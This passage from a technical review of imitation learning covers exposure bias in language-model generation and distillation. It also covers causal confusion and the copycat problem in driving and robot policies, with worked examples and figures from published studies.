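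Damaged prefixes did more harm. Shuffling the words of a real prefix lowered one of the scores by 6 to 10 per cent, but the effect faded as the model continued to write. He et al. call this self-recovery and suspect that it prevents errors from building up. They also argue that a model should best fit the prefixes that are common in its training data, and that it will write these most often. They acknowledge that a model that ignored its prefix would pass their test perfectly but write terrible text.

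Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a measure based on the bounds for behavioural cloning. They need an oracle, a distribution o that stands in for the real next-token probabilities. The model's error after a prefix is the divergence KL(o ‖ q) between the two distributions for the next token. Let ε be the average error per token on real prefixes up to length l, and let R be the total error over the first l tokens when the model writes them itself. Without any accumulation, R would be lε. The excess accumulated error is the percentage by which R exceeds this:

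100 × (R − lε) / (lε).

Suppose a model has an average error of 0.1 per token on real prefixes and a total error of 15 over 100 tokens of its own text. If errors did not accumulate, the total would be 10, so the excess is 50 per cent.

They applied the measure to the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The model continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages from their first 50 tokens up to a length of 512. A GPT-2 model with extra training on Wikipedia served as the oracle. The excess was 61 per cent with greedy decoding, 70 per cent with beam search and 39 per cent with plain sampling. The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, so the total error contains a term that grows with the square of the length.

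Perplexity, the usual held-out measure, is a rescaled form of the prediction loss. Its correlation with the error on real prefixes was 0.9997, but its correlation with the error per token on generated text was only 0.40. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do on its own prefixes.

However, this is much less than the worst case. For a text of 400 tokens, the quadratic bound allows a total error of 400 times lε, while the GPT-2 model's total with greedy decoding was about 1.6 times lε. Plain sampling is the fairer test, because greedy decoding leads to unusual prefixes for reasons unrelated to training, as the coin example shows.

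The two sets of results may also be closer than they look. If the 39 per cent for plain sampling applies at full length and the excess grows linearly with length, it would be about 5 per cent at 60 tokens, where He and colleagues found differences of 1 to 3 per cent. They might have found larger differences with longer prefixes. The measures also differ in that KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few tokens to which the model assigned almost no probability can dominate the total.

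GPT-2 was known for getting stuck in loops, and Chiang and Chen asked whether exposure bias was the reason. Under greedy decoding, 93 per cent of its texts ended in a repeating passage. They reasoned that if exposure bias was the cause, the text should already be unnatural before the loop began, and the model's internal state should be unlike any that real text produces. They found evidence of both. Shown pairs of real and generated passages from before the loop, they picked out the generated one 78 per cent of the time. They concluded that exposure bias was probably part of the cause, although meeting both conditions doesn't prove it.

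The figures from Arora and colleagues also suggest that something else contributes to loops. A common form of random sampling, which leaves out the least likely tokens, had an excess of 49 per cent, not far below that of greedy decoding. But it scored 0.22 for repeated four-token sequences, against 0.90 for greedy decoding.

### What newer measurements found

Modern models write far longer texts than GPT-2 did, and people use them for tasks where one wrong step can spoil the result. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies a very simple task of this kind. The model receives a long list of English words, each with a number. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the word's number and adds that number to a running total. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best had made a mistake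 in more than half of the runs.

Sinha and colleagues then edited the models' earlier answers, as He and colleagues had edited prefixes. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. The more errors they inserted, the lower accuracy fell. Accuracy here means adding correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Larger models were no less affected by the errors. Models that reason in writing before they answer were not affected, and could also carry out many more steps.

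This looks like strong evidence of exposure bias, but self-delusion could also explain it. In text by people, a page with several wrong sums is likely to contain more of them, so even a model that predicted such pages perfectly would make more errors after seeing errors. That would be self-delusion, because the model would be treating its own mistakes as evidence about who was writing. The exact-fit proof shows that it couldn't be exposure bias. Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and their experiment can't distinguish it from exposure bias.

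A search system shows the problem more clearly. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that retrieves, one at a time, the passages needed to answer a question and adds each one to its next query. In training, the earlier passages were always correct, but in use, on questions that need four passages, 70 per cent of its queries at the third step already contained a wrong one. The model found a passage it still needed 67 per cent of the time when the earlier passages were all correct and 28 per cent of the time when they weren't.

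Part of that difference arises because the model makes more mistakes on hard questions. Qiu and colleagues separated the effect of the mistakes from that of difficulty by deleting the wrong passages from the same queries and running them again. The success rate rose from 20.8 to 32.1 per cent, so the model's own mistakes had reduced it by about a third. This test compares each query with a cleaned version of itself, whereas the study by He and colleagues compared different prefixes.

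Exposure bias can also grow while the training loss improves. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones. They defined exposure bias as the student's error on prefixes it wrote minus its error on prefixes the teacher wrote. Some students learned only from the teacher's full distribution for each next token, while others also trained on single tokens sampled from the teacher. The students trained both ways fitted the teacher's text less well, but their exposure bias was lower by more than enough to compensate, and they scored higher on reasoning and programming tests.

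They explain this by dividing a text into bridges, where the next token must be exactly right, and gardens, where several tokens would work. Changing a plus to a minus in a calculation can make everything after it wrong, but changing "excellent" to "great" rarely matters. This distinction may explain much of the older dispute. A Wikipedia-style article has many gardens, which give a model many chances to recover, while a running total consists almost entirely of bridges.

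A widening gap in accumulated error doesn't by itself show that mistakes lead to more mistakes. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares a small image-and-text model's total error on real prefixes and on prefixes it generated itself, and finds that the gap widens with length. But the gap would widen even if the extra error per token stayed the same, because the total adds up the error from every token.

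### On-policy distillation

A larger language model can now serve as the expert that Ranzato and colleagues lacked, because it gives a probability for every possible next token after any text. Distillation means training a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The off-policy form uses texts that the teacher wrote and is ordinary behavioural cloning. On-policy distillation is close to DAgger:

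1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and gives its own probability for each token, based on the same prompt and prefix.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher's was lower.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the loss as

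Σ log [π_S(y_t | y_1 … y_{t−1}) / π_T(y_t | y_1 … y_{t−1})],

summed over the tokens y_t of an answer and averaged over answers that the student π_S writes. π_T is the teacher, and both models also see the prompt. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the token adds 2.3 to the loss. If the teacher gave it 0.8, it subtracts 0.47. In practice, each update treats the prefix as fixed, so a token receives no blame for the bad text that it leads to later. DAgger also judges every action only in its own situation.

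Averaged over the student's answers, this loss is KL(π_S ‖ π_T), the reverse divergence that Huszár wanted in 2015 but considered impractical. It is practical here because the teacher can assign a probability to anything the student writes. On-policy distillation therefore often changes both the prefixes and the direction of the divergence, and an improvement could come from either change.

The improvements can be large. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation*, a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 30 billion. The student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 23.1 to 55.3 per cent, and had already reached 51.2 per cent after ten training steps. Its average over five tests of mathematics and programming rose from 38.9 to 55.3, while the teacher averaged 68.7. Comparing the student before and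 after training doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using its own prefixes.

*DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of teaching the same student, a small GPT-2 model, and scores each by how much the student's answers overlap with reference answers. Ordinary off-policy distillation scored 17.2, and reversing the divergence without changing the prefixes gave 17.6. Three on-policy methods scored 17.5, 17.9 and 21.3. The paper's own off-policy method, which also trains the student's intermediate layers to match the teacher's, scored 21.1 and lowered the excess accumulated error without using any text from the student. Training on a model's own output is one way to reduce exposure bias, and fitting the teacher more closely is another, as the exact-fit proof would suggest.

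### When the teacher reads the student's mistakes

DAgger relies on an expert who knows what to do wherever the imitator ends up. But a teacher model is also an imitator, and a student's muddled argument may be as far from the teacher's training data as the edge of the road was from the cloned policy's.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this reversed exposure bias. With two large teachers and a 4-billion-parameter student, they found that the teachers gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did, so the feedback was mostly negative and contained little about what to write instead. They also found that the teacher's predictions after its own text and after the student's differed more as the texts got longer.

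Neither result proves much about the teacher's reliability. On average, a student always assigns its own tokens at least as high a log-probability as any other model does, because a KL divergence is never negative. A good teacher's predictions should also change when the preceding text changes.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* provides stronger evidence. It had a teacher finish answers that a weaker student had begun. The teacher could often still reach the right result after a short beginning, but its accuracy fell quickly towards the student's as the beginning got longer. In the terms of DAgger's bound, the student's mistakes had become too hard for the expert, here the teacher, to undo.

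The late parts of an answer were also poor training material. A student given feedback on only the first 30 per cent of each answer did about as well as one given feedback on the whole answer, but a student given feedback on only the last 30 per cent learned very little. The paper therefore gives later tokens less weight, starting at 1 and falling towards 0 as the disagreement between teacher and student adds up. This raised the Qwen3 student's average score on five tests from 55.3 to 57.1, and the gain was larger early in training.

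Wang, Yan and colleagues instead have the teacher intervene while the student is reasoning. The student writes one step at a time, and the teacher checks how probable each step is. The minimum acceptable probability is lower where the teacher is uncertain, since several steps may then be reasonable. When a step falls below that minimum, the method searches back for the point where the probability dropped most sharply, because an error often becomes apparent only later. The teacher then writes a correct continuation from just before that point.

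The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds the teacher's correction after it, so the student trains on an example of recovery, as ALVINN did. The method improved reasoning results by about 3 per cent on average.

If teachers are unreliable on generated text, some measurements of exposure bias are also uncertain. Arora and colleagues used a GPT-2 model as the oracle for text that another GPT-2 model had written, and Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues measured a student's error by its distance from the teacher. When the prefix is unfamiliar to the teacher, part of that distance may be the teacher's error.

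Some tasks provide correct labels without a teacher. In the search system that Qiu and colleagues studied, the passages needed for each question are on record, so the right next step is always to find one that the model hasn't retrieved yet. In every round, they ran the current model on the training questions, labelled the queries it produced, and used them for half of the training data. The new model did about as well as the old one when its history contained no mistakes, and recovered far more often after a mistake. Adding random wrong passages to correct histories gave about half of the benefit, and collecting the model's own queries only once was little better. Most of the remaining benefit came from collecting new queries as the model changed, because a better model makes different mistakes.

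## A driver that watches the brake light: causal confusion

A car that has drifted towards the kerb goes wrong because its situation is unfamiliar, but an imitator can also fail in an ordinary situation if it has learned to respond to the wrong part of it, such as the dashboard lamp that comes on when the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues imagine training two identical networks on the same drives, one with the full camera image and one with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low loss, but only the network that can't see the lamp drives well. They call this problem causal confusion or causal misidentification, and they consider its telltale symptom to be that the imitator gets worse when it has more information.

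A useless rule can look accurate on recorded data. Suppose that in 1,000 recorded frames, a driver stops for a pedestrian five times and brakes for 20 frames each time. The lamp turns on one frame after the driver presses the pedal and turns off one frame after the driver releases it. The rule "brake if the lamp is on" is then wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it is right on 990 of the 1,000 frames. On the road, the lamp turns on only if the car itself brakes, so the rule never starts braking and misses all 100 braking frames.

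### Why the lamp predicts braking

De Haan and colleagues represent the problem as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The situation at each moment consists of variables X_1 to X_n, such as the pedestrian's position and the state of the lamp. Only the variables that influence the expert's action A have an arrow to it, and the rest are called nuisance variables. The previous situation and the previous action, together called Z, have arrows to all the current variables.

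A nuisance variable can predict the action because of Z. If the driver was braking a moment ago, the lamp is on now, and the pedestrian is probably still on the road, so the driver keeps braking. When the imitator drives, its own actions become part of Z, and the lamp is no longer correlated with the pedestrian, who is still a reason to brake.

Setting a variable by hand removes the arrows into it in the causal graph. In the invented recordings, the driver brakes on 95 of the 100 frames in which the lamp is on, so P(brake | lamp on) is 0.95. If someone switched the lamp on at random moments, the driver would ignore it and brake as often as usual, so P(brake | do(lamp on)) is 0.1. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that correctly predicts the expert's response to all such interventions must have the right arrows.

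### More information, less reward

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" adds a nuisance variable, the previous action, to the imitator's input in five tasks. MountainCar is a small problem in which a weak car has to get out of a valley, Hopper is a simulated one-legged figure, and the other three are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts are programs trained by reinforcement learning. In MountainCar and Hopper, the input is a list of numbers that includes the previous action, and a comparison policy gets random noise in its place. In the games, a digit in the corner of the screen shows the previous action, and the comparison policy sees the ordinary screen. Both policies use the same network design and learn from the same demonstrations.

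All the policies had almost no error on held-out recordings. The reward of policies that were not given the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had the lower validation loss but earned less reward, so an engineer who chose between the two by validation loss would have picked the worse player.

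For evidence from a more realistic setting, de Haan and colleagues cite results that Dequan Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Wang's networks drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V using an overhead view of the road, and some also had a record of where the car had just been.

| | Held-out perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
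| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Adding the history improved prediction but worsened driving on every measure. This pattern is consistent with causal confusion, but the table doesn't establish it as the cause, because the collision figures vary widely and a record of past positions adds much more to the input than a clue to the previous action. A lack of recovery examples is a less likely explanation, because the training already included disturbances to the expert's driving.

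### Testing masks of possible causes

A common test for finding the true causes in the recordings is whether a variable still helps to predict the action when Z, which includes the previous situation and action, is already known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar. On their own, the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. Once Z was known, all three fell below 0.03 bits, and the nuisance variable kept the most. The test fails because the car's current position and speed follow exactly from the previous situation and action, so they add no information to Z, even though the expert responds to them.

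The researchers therefore use interventions to find the causes:

1. Write each guess about the causes as a mask G, a list of n ones and zeros in which a one marks a variable as a cause. Three variables allow 2³ = 8 masks.
2. Train one network for all the masks. Draw masks at random during training, set the excluded variables to zero, and have the network predict the expert's action from the remaining variables and the mask. Its input is [X ⊙ G, G], where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.
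3. Pick a mask, run the resulting policy for an episode, and record the total reward.
4. Use the rewards so far to fit a weight for each variable, which is high if masks that include the variable tend to earn more. Draw the next mask with a preference for variables with high weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and keep the most probable mask.

The weights make it practical to search the roughly one billion masks that 30 variables allow. Using them requires assuming that each variable contributes to the reward separately.

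If there is no reward to measure, the method can ask an expert instead. It runs a mixture of the masked policies, finds the situations in which they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do only in those. It then selects masks whose policies match the answers. A pedestrian in front of a car with its lamp off would be a good case to ask about, because a policy that responds to the pedestrian would brake and one that responds to the lamp would not.

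A single pixel is a poor candidate for a cause, so for the Atari games another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, each meant to describe a separate feature. This separation matters, since the reward in MountainCar after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165 when de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the variables together.

With rewards, the method came close to the comparison policy on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes, and identified the correct causes. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched a comparison policy that used compressed images, and in Enduro it improved on the confused policy. The mask it chose in Pong kept the ball and paddles and left out the digit.

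With expert queries, the method achieved higher rewards than DAgger on MountainCar and Hopper while using far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper, probably because it has to collect enough new examples to outweigh the misleading ones. The mask method only has to choose between policies it has already trained. Expert queries didn't help on the Atari games, and De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the expert didn't predict reward well enough there.

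DAgger overcame the confusion, but slowly. Each time a confused car fails to brake for a pedestrian, the expert labels that frame, which adds a training example where the brake light is off and the right action is to brake. GAIL, a method that adjusts an imitator until its rollouts resemble the expert's recordings, did about equally well whether or not its input included the previous action, but it took roughly 1,500 episodes on Hopper. Both methods train on situations that the imitator produced and include no step for identifying causes.

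### The objection that this is covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues argue that causal analysis is unnecessary here. By the standard definition, a situation s and an action a are confounded only if P(a | do(s)) differs from P(a | s). The supposed confounder in these experiments, Z, consists of an earlier situation and an earlier action, both of which are recorded. If the recordings contain every kind of situation and the data are unlimited, cloning learns the expert's response to each one. In practice, the data are limited or the model is too simple, so some error remains, concentrated in a few situations that are rare in the recordings but common when the imitator is in control.

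The invented drive fits this description. On the first frame of each stop, a pedestrian is present, the lamp is off, and the driver brakes. With enough data and a flexible enough network, cloning would learn to brake in that situation. But getting those five frames wrong adds little to a policy's training loss, and on the road the same situation arises whenever a pedestrian appears.

The two groups also use "confounder" to mean different things. Given only the lamp, seeing it lit and switching it on lead to different predictions, 0.95 and 0.1, because the car's history affects both the lamp and the need to brake. Given the whole input, the predictions agree, because the lamp adds no information about the driver once we can see the pedestrian. A cloned policy receives the whole input, so Spencer and colleagues are right that unlimited data of this kind would fix it. The causal graph still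 helps us work out which inputs will mislead an imitator with less data.

De Haan and colleagues' learning curves partly support the objection, because some of the confused policies caught up when they had many more demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues also report that cloning did reasonably well when they repeated such experiments with stronger optimisation and other kinds of model. It scored −107.8 on MountainCar, against the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper, against the expert's 3,554. These scores count against causal confusion only if the input included the previous action, since cloning without the previous action had also worked well for de Haan and colleagues.

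More recent support comes from *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which studied robots that need to remember what they have done. In one simulated task, a robot enters the code 1112134 on nine buttons whose positions change from run to run, so it has to keep track of how many it has pressed. The researchers trained a policy on its past observations, then added a second training objective, to predict the number of buttons pressed. This improved the prediction on new expert recordings, but on the policy's own rollouts, prediction accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent and the success rate from 56 to 19 per cent.

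So even training the network to extract exactly the right fact did not help, because the method it learned worked only on histories like the expert's. Mark and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations covered too few histories. Their remedy still resembles a mask, because the policy receives only the past images that show key moments, such as button presses. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, picks out these moments. Two runs that differ only in unimportant details then give the policy similar inputs.

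Spencer and colleagues concede that with a hidden confounder, cloning would do badly even with unlimited data. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot that has to cross a windy maze. The imitator isn't given the direction its body is facing, only a noisy compass reading that the wind also affects. Policies that use the compass steer the robot into walls when the wind changes direction, while causal methods ignore it and steer by position, joint angles and speeds.

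The brake lamp can belong to either category, depending on what the camera can see. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* treats the road hazard as a hidden variable that makes the driver brake and the lamp light up. If the camera can't see the hazard, masking the lamp removes a misleading clue, but the car still lacks the information it needs to decide when to brake. In the version by de Haan and colleagues, the camera can see the pedestrian.

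### When the lamp and the pedestrian never come apart

The argument for plain cloning also assumes that the recordings contain every kind of situation. If the lamp in the invented drive turned on and off in the same frames as the driver pressed and released the brake, no frame would show a pedestrian without a lit lamp. "Brake for the pedestrian" and "brake for the lamp" would both be right on all 1,000 frames, and on a million more of the same kind. The network would learn whichever rule was easier.

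This is still covariate shift in the loose sense, since the imitator meets a situation that the expert never met. But Spencer and colleagues' proposed remedy, giving more weight to recordings of situations that the imitator often reaches, can't work if no such recordings exist. In their terms, this can be the hard regime. Resolving the causal confusion then requires information beyond the recordings, such as an expert's answer, a reward, or knowledge of what a brake light is for.

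In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) ask the human teacher which objects matter. Suppose a robot is learning to pick up a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl. From the demonstrations alone, it can't tell whether to go to the cup or to the place next to the bowl. The teacher therefore attaches physical markers to the objects that matter and describes the task in words, and the robot learns from these to filter out irrelevant parts of its camera images. It needs the markers only during training. In their user study, people spent less total time teaching, even with the extra work of marking.

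Guo and colleagues describe another case of causal confusion, which they say no amount of data can fix. They leave a robot's large base model unchanged, have a person take over when the robot goes wrong, and train a small network to add corrections. Each correction is the person's action minus the base model's action. If the small network also receives the base model's action as an input, it can cancel that action and substitute its own. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction is then the same problem as cloning the person from scratch. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the base model succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time. Adding the small network raised this to 95 per cent, but giving that network the base model's action lowered it to 40 per cent.

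The proof doesn't make failure inevitable, though. A perfect clone of the person would place the pad well, and the small network does badly because it has too few takeovers to learn a whole task from. More data would therefore help here, whereas it wouldn't with a lamp that always matches the brake. The experiment is good evidence that an extra input can do harm, but it fits the explanation by Spencer and colleagues better than Guo and colleagues suggest.

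### Robots that respond to the camera angle

Today's general-purpose robot policies are often vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Their training data come from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. The background or camera angle can therefore reveal which task the robot will do, just as the brake light revealed that the driver was braking.

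In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three such models to put a spoon on a towel. The models had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings, one part of which includes this task. In simulation, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from another part of the collection.

They then deliberately produced the fault in a real robot arm. They trained π0, a widely studied vision-language-action model, on one object filmed from one camera position and a second object filmed from another. When they asked for one object but filmed from the position paired with the other, the model tended to carry out the other object's task. It succeeded in only 20 per cent of trials and scored 0.6 for shortcut use, on a scale where 0 means none. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed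 from both positions, reduced the shortcut score to 0 and raised success to 75 per cent. Generating artificial images of each recording from the other camera position also helped, reducing the score to 0.15 and raising success to 55 per cent.

Xing and colleagues explain this with a formula for two sets of recordings that have no camera views and no tasks in common. If views and tasks are independent within each set, the normalised mutual information between view and task is

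4 / (C + 4).

This measure is 1 when the view and the task determine each other and 0 when they are unrelated. C is the total entropy, in bits, of the views and tasks within the two sets. With one view and one task in each set, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common views and four equally common tasks in each set, every entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the measure is 1/3. The view still reveals which set a recording belongs to, which is one bit of information about the task. The measure falls because there is more left to learn about the task, so variety within each set weakens the shortcut without removing it. The third object helped more because it gave the two sets something in common.

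Variety can even make the problem worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera views from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own view, one model's success rate on new combinations of task and view dropped to zero.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, used a similar test in simulation. In training, the model saw five tasks only from the left and five others only from the right. When they swapped the sides, it never completed the task it was given, and 73 per cent of the time it carried out a task it had seen from that side in training. Pretraining on other robot recordings with altered camera angles, backgrounds and lighting hardly helped. The model then succeeded 2 per cent of the time and still did a task from the other set 69 per cent of the time. Artificial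 views had worked for Xing and colleagues, probably because they showed the tested tasks from both sides. Here, training still showed each tested task from only one side.

Kim and colleagues got much better results by using the altered recordings differently. They trained an encoder, a network that summarises a video clip as a list of numbers, to produce the same summary for two versions of a movement that differed only in appearance. The robot's policy then learned to predict the summary of what should happen next, and to base its actions partly on that prediction. Success with swapped sides rose to 58 per cent and shortcuts fell to 5 per cent. For a real robot trained on red targets seen only from the left and blue ones only from the right, success after the swap rose from 29.7 to 80.2 per cent.

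This method requires people to decide in advance which differences in appearance don't matter, much as the teacher with the markers decides which objects do. It also helps only with those differences. In a separate benchmark, the policy succeeded in 68.4 per cent of tasks when the camera angle changed, but in only 2.9 per cent when the instructions changed.

The wrong object can mislead an imitator as much as the wrong view can. In *What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm that had learned to move an object into a container succeeded in more than 98 per cent of trials in a tidy scene. With similar-looking objects and containers around, success fell to 39.5 per cent when the right container stayed in one place and 14 per cent when its position varied. The arm could still do the movements. In a test with three other objects of the same colour, it picked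 up the right one only 39.2 per cent of the time, but when it did, it nearly always lifted and placed it correctly. Pasting images of similar objects into the training pictures raised success to 100 per cent with the container in a fixed position and 64 per cent with its position varied.

Masking an input isn't an option if the robot needs it for the task, as with written instructions. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models. When they swapped the requested object with another one, five of the models almost always reached for the place where the requested object had been in training. When they left the scene alone but asked for a different object in it, three models ignored the new instruction and went to the usual place for that scene. The others mostly went to the place where the newly requested object had been in training.

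One of the six, π0.5, did locate moved objects. Its internal attention shifted to the object's new position, but the arm usually still went to the old one. The instruction affects this model's actions both directly and through the part of the network that processes the image. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time, which is like masking the network's connections instead of its inputs. With both routes open, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

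With the direct route blocked, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes. Both routes led to the same place throughout training, so nothing in the demonstrations showed that one of them would fail when the object moved. Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the image route's effect and removed the direct route's effect each time the model generated a movement, without retraining it. On a benchmark with moved objects, this raised the task completion rate from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent.

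## Policies that repeat their last action: the copycat problem

Suppose a recorded driver switches between braking and accelerating in only 5 per cent of time steps. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is then right 95 per cent of the time on held-out recordings, without using the camera. If this policy takes over a stationary car with the brake on, it keeps braking and the car never moves. A policy that responded to traffic lights might drive much better, but if it were right only 92 per cent of the time on the recordings, training would favour the one that copies.

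The copycat problem is the kind of causal confusion in which the nuisance correlate is the previous action. De Haan and colleagues deliberately added the previous action to their policies' input. In practice, the previous action usually comes in with inputs the policy needs, such as the car's speed or the last few camera images.

### Cars that stop and don't start again

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes a network that drove in the CARLA simulator using a camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. The speed is useful because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is going. But in the training recordings, a car that is standing still almost always stays still the next moment. The network learned to associate a speed of zero with no throttle, so the car stopped too often and had trouble starting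 again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

They tested it with a benchmark called NoCrash, in which the car must reach a destination in time and without a collision. They attributed a failure to inertia if the car stood still, with no throttle, for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose as they increased the training data from 2 hours of driving to 100, and in most conditions the network trained on 10 hours did best overall. They think extra hours mostly repeat common situations, so the amount of data grows faster than its variety. Results also varied a lot between training runs. Of two networks that differed only in random seed, one had more collisions and the other often stopped for no good reason.

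As a remedy, they trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as to drive. This forces the image-processing layers to pick up visual clues to the right speed, such as a clear road or a green light, so the policy depends less on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, the change raised the success rate from 66 to 90 per cent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic. It made little difference in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

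### Copying an action that isn't in the input

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They showed that a policy can copy its previous action without receiving it as an input, because two successive observations show how the body has just moved. They expect the problem wherever the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and past actions are easy to work out from the observations.

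Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated bodies, including Hopper and Walker2d. The policies received joint positions but not speeds, so they needed at least two successive observations to tell how the body was moving. To measure copying, the researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, once on the expert's runs and once on the policy's. The policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's on all six bodies; they would have been about equally predictable if the policy had behaved like the expert. On Hopper the prediction error was 0.0011 for the policy and 0.0086 for the expert, and on a humanoid it was 0.018 and 0.69, respectively.

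The more predictable a policy's actions were relative to the expert's, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it tended to earn. One Walker2d figure fell because it kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it, and some HalfCheetah figures never started to run. The correlation alone is weak evidence that copying caused the low rewards, since a figure that gets stuck for any other reason also repeats itself.

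A second observation still improved the reward on five of the six bodies, so removing the history would not have been a good solution. On Walker2d, for example, the reward was 363 with one observation, 592 with two and 2,428 for the expert.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, worked out roughly when training will favour copying. Let ε be the share of frames in which past actions don't predict the expert's next one, and let each of these frames add 1 to the loss of a policy that copies. Its average loss is then ε, and training prefers it to the policy that would drive best if

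loss of the best driver > ε.

In the opening example, the inequality is 0.08 > 0.05. The rule explains why copying is more likely when the expert's actions change rarely and the images are hard to interpret. It doesn't prove that training will produce copying, because a third policy might have a lower loss than the other two and also drive well.

### Leaving the last action out

The simplest remedy is to withhold past actions from the policy. *Conditional Optimal Transport and Triangular Maps for Imitation Learning* (2026) does this because including them made its policies worse in early tests. Withholding them may not be enough if another input contains much the same information, as Lee (2026) found in *Aero-VPA* with a simulated drone flying through forests.

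Lee's policy learned from about 5.5 million frames of expert flight. On held-out frames, its median error was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of its 60 missions. To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with its value from another frame. The expert's commands in two such frames typically differed by 1.13 metres per second. Swapping the last command changed the policy's output by 0.85, while swapping the camera image or the destination changed it by 0.01. The policy was repeating its last command and barely using the camera.

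When Lee retrained the policy without the last command, it copied the drone's measured velocity instead and again completed no missions. One round of DAgger raised the success rate to 21.1 per cent on a larger set of 180 missions. Lee then ran two more rounds and withheld both the last command and the velocity. This policy did respond to the image and the destination, but it fitted the expert's flights poorly and completed 13.3 per cent of missions.

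Copying may not have been the only obstacle. In 34 per cent of the frames that the first DAgger policy reached, the expert's command pointed where the camera had no usable view. Those images couldn't show whether the way was clear, so fixing the copying would not have been enough. Lee also trained each version only once.

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, tested whether a simulated car could do something new after a familiar start. They kept the first second of 3,888 traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo and added new destinations that required the car to turn, change lanes or go straight on, which made 9,096 test cases. An imitation planner reached its destination in 51 per cent of the original scenes but only 31 per cent of the new cases, even though it could choose whichever of its six predicted paths ended nearest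 the goal.

Adding reinforcement learning raised completion on the new cases to 50 per cent and reduced getting stuck from 45 to 1 per cent. But collisions rose from 16 to 22 per cent and driving off the road from 9 to 27 per cent, although Zhou and colleagues describe the combined planner as safer. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of copying, because the reinforcement learner received the destination as an input, while the imitation planner used it only to choose among finished paths.

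### Removing past actions from the representation

If a policy needs images that reveal its last action, engineers can try to remove that information inside the network. Wen and colleagues did this in 2020 with a second network, called an adversary. An encoder turns the observations into a list of numbers, e_t, from which a decoder predicts the expert's next action, a_t. The adversary learns to predict the previous action, a_{t−1}, from the same numbers, and training rewards the encoder when the adversary predicts badly.

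Removing everything about the previous action would do too much damage, because in a smooth movement it is nearly the same as the next action. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the correct next action. It then has no use for anything in e_t that the next action already reveals, so the encoder only has to remove what is specific to the previous one. The encoder and decoder minimise

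(error in predicting a_t) − α × (adversary's error in predicting a_{t−1}) + λ × (information in e_t).

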